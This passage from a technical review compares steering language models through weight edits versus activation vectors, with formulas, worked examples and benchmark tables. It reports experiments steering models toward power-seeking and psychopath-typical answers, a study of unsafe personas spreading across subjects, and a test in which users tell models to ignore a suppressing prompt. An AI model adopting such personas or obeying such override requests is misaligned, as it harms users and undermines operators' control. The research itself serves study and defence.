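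The reference set can be small. CrispEdit kept the model's mathematics score at 75.0% with 100 samples, but the score fell to 57.5% with 10.

### Does CrispEdit need a measurement function?

Rosser cites CrispEdit as an example of steering that requires a measurement function or contrastive pairs. CrispEdit uses no contrastive pairs, only prompts with the desired answers and reference texts for the abilities to preserve. Its loss on the answers is a negative log-probability, which fits a broad definition of a measurement function, but nobody has to design a special formula. Rosser is right that the user has to know the desired change in advance.

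CrispEdit also doesn't produce a steering vector in the usual sense. It recomputes the gradient after every update, and Ikram and colleagues did not test scaling the total change up or down. They suggest changing style and removing harmful outputs as future uses.

Rosser calls adding an atom analogous to CrispEdit, but Rosser keeps only the axes with the sharpest curvature, which CrispEdit discards. Keeping these axes may explain how an atom can have such a large effect, and it suggests that pushing along atoms is risky. However, Rosser measured curvature on the fine-tuning data, and an axis that is sharp there could be flat on Wikipedia. One could measure each atom's curvature on general text, or pass its vector through CrispEdit's mask and check whether it still steers.

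### Editing a small share of the columns

*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a model has to be edited to change a factual answer. The researchers treat each column of a weight matrix as a unit, since each input number multiplies one column to produce part of the output. For a concept such as "music", they take the output vectors of its tokens and subtract those of other concepts. They then use the average Jacobian of the later layers to convert the result into a direction $d$ at the output of each matrix. Moving along $d$ should raise the scores of the concept's tokens.

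They edit the columns most relevant to the concept. With $\hat d$ as $d$ scaled to length 1, the two basic edits to a column $w$ are

$$\text{ablation: } w - \lambda\,\hat d\,(\hat d \cdot w) \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } w + \lambda\,\|w\|\,\hat d$$

For $w = (3, 4)$ and $\hat d = (1, 0)$, at a strength of 1, ablation gives (0, 4) and steering gives (8, 4). A third edit, swapping, ablates the original answer and steers towards a new one. Cui and colleagues allowed strengths of up to 8, at which ablation would give (−21, 4), reversing the component along $\hat d$ and making it seven times as large rather than just removing it.

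They tried ten factual concepts in 21 models and edited between 0.05% and 5% of the columns. In only 66 of the 210 combinations did the unedited model give the expected answer. When they edited attention and feed-forward matrices together, the peak results for those 66 were:

- 61 successes for ablation, with 5% of the columns edited
- 28 successes for steering, with 0.1–0.2% edited
- 23 successes for swapping, with 5% edited

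Steering may have peaked early because they chose $\lambda$ with 0.2% of the columns edited and kept it for every other share. At 5%, the same $\lambda$ applies to 25 times as many columns, so the total change has about five times the norm. Editing more columns might have worked better with a smaller $\lambda$.

As a control, Cui and colleagues edited the same number of other columns along random directions, with changes of the same length. Averaged over all settings, the chosen edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%. For edits to all matrix types together, the figures were 49.49% and 3.27%. This is good evidence that the choice of columns and direction matters, even though it comes from a single random draw. But the control doesn't match curvature. The chosen directions were selected for a strong effect on the output, so these edits probably disturb the model more than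 random ones of equal length. The paper reports the edited models' answers and token probabilities, but no tests of general ability.

### Why is suppression easier than amplification?

Ablation succeeded more than twice as often as steering in this experiment, and Rosser's atoms also reduced most behaviours more easily than they increased them. Rosser suggests that stopping a behaviour requires disrupting only one pathway, while strengthening it requires making it win out over many alternatives.

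An edit has to break the right step to suppress an answer. If breaking any step were enough, random edits should suppress answers too, but they seldom did. Even if every success of the random control on all matrix types came from ablation, its average success rate would be below 10%.

The idea of competing alternatives has better support: suppression succeeds if any other answer wins, but steering needs one particular answer to win. Steering raised the probability of some token of the new answer in all 210 combinations, but the new answer appeared in only 28 of 66. The probability test is lenient, since a rise at any one of several positions counts. Suppose a model always writes the most likely word, and gives "Italy" a probability of 0.60, "Spain" 0.30 and "France" 0.01. Lowering the score of "Italy" by 0.7 is enough to make the model write "Spain" instead, but making it write "France" requires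 raising the score of "France" by 4.1.

Rosser's proposed ceiling for numbered lists could also apply to code. Only about 60% of the questions invited code, and the atom gained 16 of the 18 points available below that level, although the bulleted-list atom shows that this isn't a hard limit. A ceiling can't explain Cui and colleagues' results, because the unedited model doesn't give the new answer, which leaves plenty of room for its frequency to increase.

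Damaged output could produce the same asymmetry. The damage is quadratic in $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ harm the model to a similar degree. If a direction shifts a behaviour by 20 points in each direction, and damage removes 15 points either way, the measured changes are +5 and −35. Cui and colleagues' scoring is open to a milder version of this problem, because it counts an ablation as successful whenever the original answer is missing. One model described the Grand Mosque of Paris as standing in "the 10th arrondissement of Paris, France". After the edit, it left out "of Paris, France" but kept the arrondissement, and this counted as a success.

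Damage can also be mistaken for amplification. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of which instruction a model follows when two conflict, gives an example of an over-steered model that passed an automatic check without answering the question. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that activation steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting, but did 40 to 60 points worse than prompting at making a model play Marie Curie or a doctor. Amplification is therefore not always hard, but a less reliable model will hallucinate more, so some of the increase in hallucination could be damage.

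Suppressing a behavior may remove more than intended, even when the model's output stays fluent. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) steered Qwen3-4B against giving up correct answers when a user objects. The rate of giving in fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate of correcting wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had become less likely to change any answer, right or wrong, and its accuracy stayed the same.

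Subtracting a direction also differs from removing it, because subtraction can push the activations' component along that direction past zero. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tests suppression by removal, which leaves the component at zero. When *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) subtracts a direction for publishing, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rise, because those tokens point the opposite way. The paper avoids this with a gate that subtracts only positive contributions.

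The ceiling best explains most of Rosser's small increases, and competition between answers best explains Cui and colleagues' gap. Damage to the model could contribute to both. Isolating its contribution would require comparing edits that have the same effect on general text, and counting fluent answers that lack the behaviour separately from broken ones.

### Adding several directions at once

For two directions, the quadratic cost is

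$$\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_1^2\, v_1^\top H v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_2^2\, v_2^\top H v_2 + \alpha_1\alpha_2\, v_1^\top H v_2$$

The last term is the interference. It can be large even if the directions are at right angles. Suppose two parameters do nearly the same job, so that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}50.5&49.5\\49.5&50.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising either parameter by 0.1 causes about 0.25 of damage. Raising both causes 1.0, twice the sum of the separate amounts. Raising one and lowering the other causes only 0.01, because the changes almost cancel. If the directions don't interfere, their damage adds up, and ten directions stay within the limit for one if each has about a third of its usual strength.

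If two atoms change the LoRA factors by $\Delta B_1, \Delta A_1$ and $\Delta B_2, \Delta A_2$, multiplying the combined factors produces the terms $\Delta B_1 \Delta A_2$ and $\Delta B_2 \Delta A_1$, which neither atom produces on its own. As with a single atom, storing the linear part as a separate update avoids these extra terms.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure interference by how often a model with two task vectors answers differently from the model with only the relevant one. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) applies this measure to an image classifier. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model reduced interference, and adding a K-FAC penalty during fine-tuning reduced it further. The remaining interference occurred mostly at strengths above 1. In language models, Zhu and colleagues found that interference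 between task vectors also depends on the kind of prompt, so vectors that interfere little on one set of texts may interfere more on another.

A sequential version of CrispEdit gives the best results for making many changes to one language model. It makes the edits in batches of 100 and adds each batch's curvature to a running estimate, so that later edits avoid directions that matter to earlier ones. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, the model answered 71.1% correctly with the template, compared with 3.6% for ordinary sequential fine-tuning. But each batch started from the already edited model and could adjust to it, which isn't possible when vectors are computed separately and then added.

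Cui and colleagues' results also suggest that editing more types of matrix increases the effect, but less than proportionally. Their figures imply an average success rate of about 27% for edits to a single type of matrix, compared with 49% for edits to all five types at once.

Rosser lists combining atoms as future work, so there are no measurements of combinations yet. If the mapping back to the weights divides by the square roots of the curvatures again, the interference term for two atoms, each at a strength of 1, is their inner product in the whitened space. Computing it for all 124,750 pairs of the 500 atoms would take seconds. This would show which pairs are likely to disturb the model's predictions on the fine-tuning data, but not whether a model with both atoms would show both behaviours.

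## Does steering through weights work better than steering through activations?

In the fairest comparisons so far, steering through weights has no general advantage over steering through activations. Low-rank weight changes worked better than single vectors in the smallest model tested and worse in the largest. How researchers obtained a direction usually mattered more than where they added it. Changing the weights in every layer had a much stronger effect than adding a vector at one layer, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing weights from the effect of steering at more layers.

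### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison should use the same training examples and target behaviour for both methods. It should also set their strengths so that both reduce the model's general ability by the same amount, because either can usually produce more of a behaviour by doing more damage. Suppose a weight change puts bullets in 80% of answers and lowers exam accuracy by 10 points, while an activation vector puts them in 60% and lowers accuracy by 1 point. If the weight change puts bullets in only 50% of answers when weakened enough to lower accuracy by 1 point, the vector is the better method.

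A fair comparison should also put similar effort into tuning each method. Sun and colleagues, for example, searched far more settings for their weight edits than for one of the steering methods they compared them with. The methods should also act on the same number of layers, since acting on 30 layers can have more effect than acting on one.

### The AxBench ranking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores a steered behaviour together with its side effects. The concepts to steer towards are short descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, such as "terms related to apple trees", and each comes with 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept. The steered model answers ten everyday instructions, and a language model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

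The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the final score zero. Five of the ten instructions are for choosing the strength, and the other five are for measuring the result. This avoids the inflated scores that come from reporting the best of several strengths.

The table gives scores for two Gemma-2 models, each steered at two layers.

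| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained rank-one method | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting clearly worked best on the larger model. LoReFT, a form of ReFT, came closest. It acts on the activations, although researchers often class it as fine-tuning. The autoencoder features came last, even though the concepts were descriptions of those features.

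### The same tuning budget for each method

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors, LoRA and LoReFT on these concepts more carefully. All three learned from the same 72 pairs of answers per concept. Each combination of method and training objective got the same number of search runs, 72 for the smaller models and 168 for the larger ones. Wu and colleagues also trained with a random strength at each step, so the LoRA correction learned to work at a range of strengths, as a steering direction should.

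The paper's own objective, RePS, rewards the model for preferring the answer with the concept when the intervention is on and the ordinary answer when the intervention runs in reverse. The table gives the scores with this objective.

| Gemma model | Prompting | Vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
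| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 |
| 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 |

LoRA beat the vector at both layers of the 2B model, but the vector was far ahead of LoRA at one layer of the 9B model and on the two largest models. Training the vector properly also closed most of its gap to LoReFT. All three methods could beat prompting on the 2B model, but none did on models with 9 billion or more parameters.

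The result for large models doesn't prove that steering through weights works worse. LoRA and LoReFT may have overfitted, because they acted in four layers and had many more parameters to learn from only 72 pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that a longer search might raise both methods' scores. Scores also aren't directly comparable across model sizes, because the 12B and 27B models were tested on fewer concepts and could write longer answers.

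### One formula for three interventions

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues write weight and activation interventions as changes to the same linear step:

$$h_{\text{out}} = (W + \alpha_1 \Delta W)\,h_{\text{in}} + (b + \alpha_2 \Delta b)$$

Local weight tuning, which retrains one part of the network and freezes the rest, can change both $W$ and $b$. LoRA changes only $W$, and a steering vector changes only $b$. With the formula, researchers can vary the strength of all three in the same way, but the methods aren't interchangeable, since only the steering vector shifts every input by the same amount.

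The next step is to separate what the model prefers from how well it does the task. Xu and colleagues take a question $q$ with two prepared answers, $A_+$ with the concept and $A_-$ with its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. They assume that the probability of each answer is a product:

$$P(A_+ \mid q) = P(u \mid q)\,P(+ \mid q), \qquad P(A_- \mid q) = P(u \mid q)\,P(- \mid q)$$

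Here $u$ means that the model produces a valid answer at all, and the two preference probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the equations removes $u$, and adding them removes the preference, which gives two measures in log-odds:

$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{P(A_+)}{P(A_-)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{P(A_+) + P(A_-)}{1 - P(A_+) - P(A_-)}$$

Suppose steering raises the probability of the glowing review from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowers that of the scathing one from 0.08 to 0.01. Preference rises from −1.39 to 1.79. Utility falls from −2.20 to −2.59, because the two reviews together have become less likely.

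The preference measure is sound because it is just the difference between two losses. The utility measure is more doubtful because it counts only two prepared texts as valid, so a model that switches to an equally good review in different words loses utility. To reduce the effect of length, Xu and colleagues sometimes replace an answer's probability with its average probability per token. Two such averages can sum to more than 1, which leaves the utility formula undefined.

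### How preference and utility change with strength

All three interventions produced curves of a similar shape. Preference rose in proportion to steering strength at small strengths, then more slowly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction, though weak steering sometimes improved it.

Xu and colleagues explain this with the region of activation space that ordinary text occupies. A push in a straight line eventually leaves that region, and the later layers, which never learned to handle such activations, process them less reliably. They model reliability as

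$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the strength at which the activation lies in the ordinary region, and $L$ and $p$ control how fast reliability falls on either side. Utility is proportional to $D(\alpha)$ plus a constant. Preference is $(a\alpha + c)\,D(\alpha)$ plus a constant, so it gains from the push and loses from the unreliability. With $a = 1$, $L = 4$, $p = 1$ and everything else zero, the formulas give:

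| Strength α | Reliability $D$ | Preference $\alpha D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Increasing the strength beyond 2 reduces both preference and reliability. With $p = 0.5$, preference would instead keep rising towards a ceiling of 2 while reliability kept falling.

The formulas explain over 95% of the variation in the measured curves in most cases, but this is weaker support than it seems. The preference formula has up to nine adjustable numbers, since positive and negative strengths get separate values of $\alpha_0$, $L$ and $p$, and a formula this flexible can fit many smooth curves. For the test questions, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves again instead of predicting them from the training questions. The fits also don't use any measurement of how far the activations had moved from the ordinary region.

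### What each intervention achieved

Xu and colleagues then compared the interventions at a single layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They either changed the feed-forward output matrix, directly or with LoRA, or added a vector to the residual stream. Their training objective, SPLIT, applies the ordinary loss to both answers and adds a penalty when preference falls below a chosen margin. The table gives harmonic means for ten AxBench concepts, on which the unsteered models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

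| Training method | Gemma: matrix | Gemma: LoRA | Gemma: vector | Qwen: matrix | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Difference of averages (no training) | – | – | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 |

Each score averages the ratings of 80 answers. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.6, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.1, so the three interventions are indistinguishable on Gemma. On Qwen, the vector did best with every objective, and its lead over the retrained matrix is too large to be chance. SPLIT beat RePS in four of the six comparisons, which is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests.

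The untrained difference of averages, in the bottom row, scored 0.4 to 0.65 below the trained vectors, although both go into the same place. The gap was wider on personality questions, where the model had to choose answers typical of a psychopath. Trained vectors reached 88% to 99% and trained weight changes 96% to 100%, while the difference of averages reached 53% and 55%, barely above the unsteered 50%. On power-seeking, which a judge rated from 0 to 4, all the trained interventions scored between 3.05 and 3.66. The difference of averages scored 2.95 on Gemma and 3.17 on Qwen, up from 1.87 and 2.24 without steering.

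This design is the cleanest test of the three forms because it holds the data and layer fixed. But it also removes what may be weight steering's main advantage, that one direction can change every layer at once, as Rosser's atoms do. Xu and colleagues describe their tuning only as reasonable, so some forms may have been tuned more than others.

### Turning a weight change into a vector

A more direct way to compare the two places is to start with a weight change and compute the activation vector that best imitates it. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do this for LoRA adapters. If $s$ is the strength of an adapter and $h_\ell(x, s)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for text $x$, their vector is the average rate of change at zero:

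$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h_\ell(x_i, s)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=0}$$

For a change to a single matrix, the vector is $\Delta W \bar h$, the constant part of the shift at that matrix's output. For a change spread over many layers, it also includes the effects of the changes in earlier layers on later ones. The vector is less accurate if the shift varies from text to text or changes nonlinearly as the strength grows.

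The experiments used adapters trained for three writing styles on about 10,000 examples each, in three models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. A classifier then measured how often the steered models' outputs showed a style, alone or combined with the others.

| Style | Adapters added to the weights | Vector derived from the adapters | Contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 94.3% | 63.5% | 42.9% |
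| Archaic, elaborate language | 66.1% | 44.2% | 37.3% |
| Overcomplicated analogies | 74.2% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Average | 78.2% | 42.6% | 27.4% |

Bullet points lost the least effect when the weights were translated into a vector, and analogies lost the most. This makes sense if a constant push towards a bullet character is enough to start a list, while an analogy has to fit the question. A second version of the method adds small corrections that make the adapters combine better and keep their effect on activations closer to linear. It raised the average to 79.9% for the weights and 46.4% for the derived vector.

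The weights' lead of about 36 points doesn't isolate the effect of steering through weights, because the adapters changed every layer and the vectors acted at only one. The classifier also measures only style, not damage to the model, and it was trained on the same kind of rewritten answers as the adapters. The derived vector's advantage over rival activation methods comes mostly from one model. With the corrections, it averaged 64.7% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 25.4% for the best rival, but on Gemma-4-E2B it averaged 32.0%, compared with 31.3%.

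### Inputs unlike the training data

Vectors and weight changes that do equally well on familiar questions may still generalise differently, as the forum post on weight arithmetic suggests.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how an unsafe persona spreads from one subject area to another. It measures this spread with a generalisation slope, which relates the rise in unsafe answers in a new area to the rise in the original one. When the researchers fine-tuned only part of the model, the slope fell almost steadily as they moved that part to later layers. Activation steering showed no such trend across layers. It produced the most unsafe answers at a middle layer, and its slopes were noisy, especially at layers where steering had little effect.

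The layer where a vector works best is therefore a poor guide to which weights to change to limit or encourage spreading. But these results concern the pattern across layers, and don't establish that weight changes generalise better than activation steering when both produce the same level of behaviour and the same loss of ability.

### Learned directions against supervised ones

Claims that "steering" lost to "fine-tuning" often mix up two distinctions, one between activations and weights, and the other between directions learned without labels and directions computed for a named behaviour. Most direct tests of learned directions have been done on activations.

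Results from steering through activations depend heavily on how the feature is chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects features by an output score, a proxy for how well they steer, and nearly triples the autoencoder result from *AxBench* on the 9B model. At layer 31, this puts the features first among what the paper calls representation-based methods. That group cannot include LoReFT, which scored higher at that layer (0.764). At layer 20, the features reach 90.7% of the group's best score. If that best score is ReFT-r1's, the features score about 0.57, well below the 0.892 that Wu and colleagues later got from a trained vector at the same layer.

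*Steering LLMs?* instead matches features to the tags that users gave their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For example, a feature counts as "baseball" if it is active on many of the words in posts with that tag and on few words elsewhere. Features chosen this way scored close to AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting. These results aren't directly comparable with AxBench's, because the tags are simpler than AxBench's concepts (prompting also scored higher on the tags) and more answers were available for choosing each feature's strength. The features are learned without supervision, but using labelled posts to choose among them is a form of supervision.

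Sparsity itself may add little to steering. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers answers towards different levels of thinking, such as remembering or evaluating. On the "understand" level, optimising sparse features scored 0.950, while a version labelled dense scored 0.907 and a contrastive vector scored 0.752. The dense version therefore achieved most of the gain over the contrastive vector.

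None of these studies compares a learned direction in the weights with a supervised one. A researcher could do so for Rosser's bulleted-list atom by testing four interventions on one model: the atom, an adapter fine-tuned to write lists, and the activation vectors that Kunda and colleagues' formula derives from each. Comparing the atom with its own vector would isolate the effect of steering through weights instead of activations. Comparing the atom with the adapter would isolate the effect of using a learned direction instead of a supervised one. In both comparisons, the interventions would need to act on the same layers and change the loss on ordinary text by the same amount.

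### Running a steered model

Since neither steering through weights nor steering through activations works better, the choice may depend on practical differences. A LoRA adapter is a compromise between the two, because an operator can either merge it into the weights or keep it separate while the model runs.

| | Activation vector | Separate LoRA adapter | Merged weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
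| Extra work per token | One vector addition per steered layer | About 0.4% more multiplications in each adapted 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, at rank 8 | None |
| Storage per behaviour | A few kilobytes per layer | 4.4 MB for an adapter of Rosser's size | 8 GB for a full copy of a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Different behaviours in one batch | Each request adds its own vector | Possible, with software that handles several adapters | Needs several copies of the model |
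| Switching off | Stop adding the vector | Detach the adapter | Reload the original weights |
| Access while running | Software that can alter activations | Software that can load adapters | Any software that runs the model |
| Inspection | Log the vector and its strength | Examine the adapter file | Subtract the original weights |

The small figures for extra work include only arithmetic. Wu and colleagues note that swapping adapters during generation adds computing overhead, while merging them is impractical for a service that offers many. A company that needs one permanent change for all its users should therefore merge it into the weights, while a service with a thousand personal styles should keep its vectors or adapters separate.

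Merging can also lose part of the change to rounding. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Adding 0.00005 to such a weight rounds back to the original value. When a direction consists of small changes to millions of weights, some of them can vanish this way, and subtracting the direction afterwards may not restore the original weights exactly. It is safer to keep an untouched copy and test the merged model than to assume that it matches the unmerged one.

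Prompting requires no changes to weights or activations, but users can ask a model to ignore a prompt. Wu and colleagues told models to avoid certain features, such as particular formats, and then had users ask them to ignore that instruction. On the 27B model, a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275 for suppression, and a trained vector scored 0.734. Without such attacks, on a different set of concepts, prompting scored higher, 1.258 to 1.031. A user's instructions can't remove a vector or a merged weight change, but of these two, Wu and colleagues tested only vectors for suppression.
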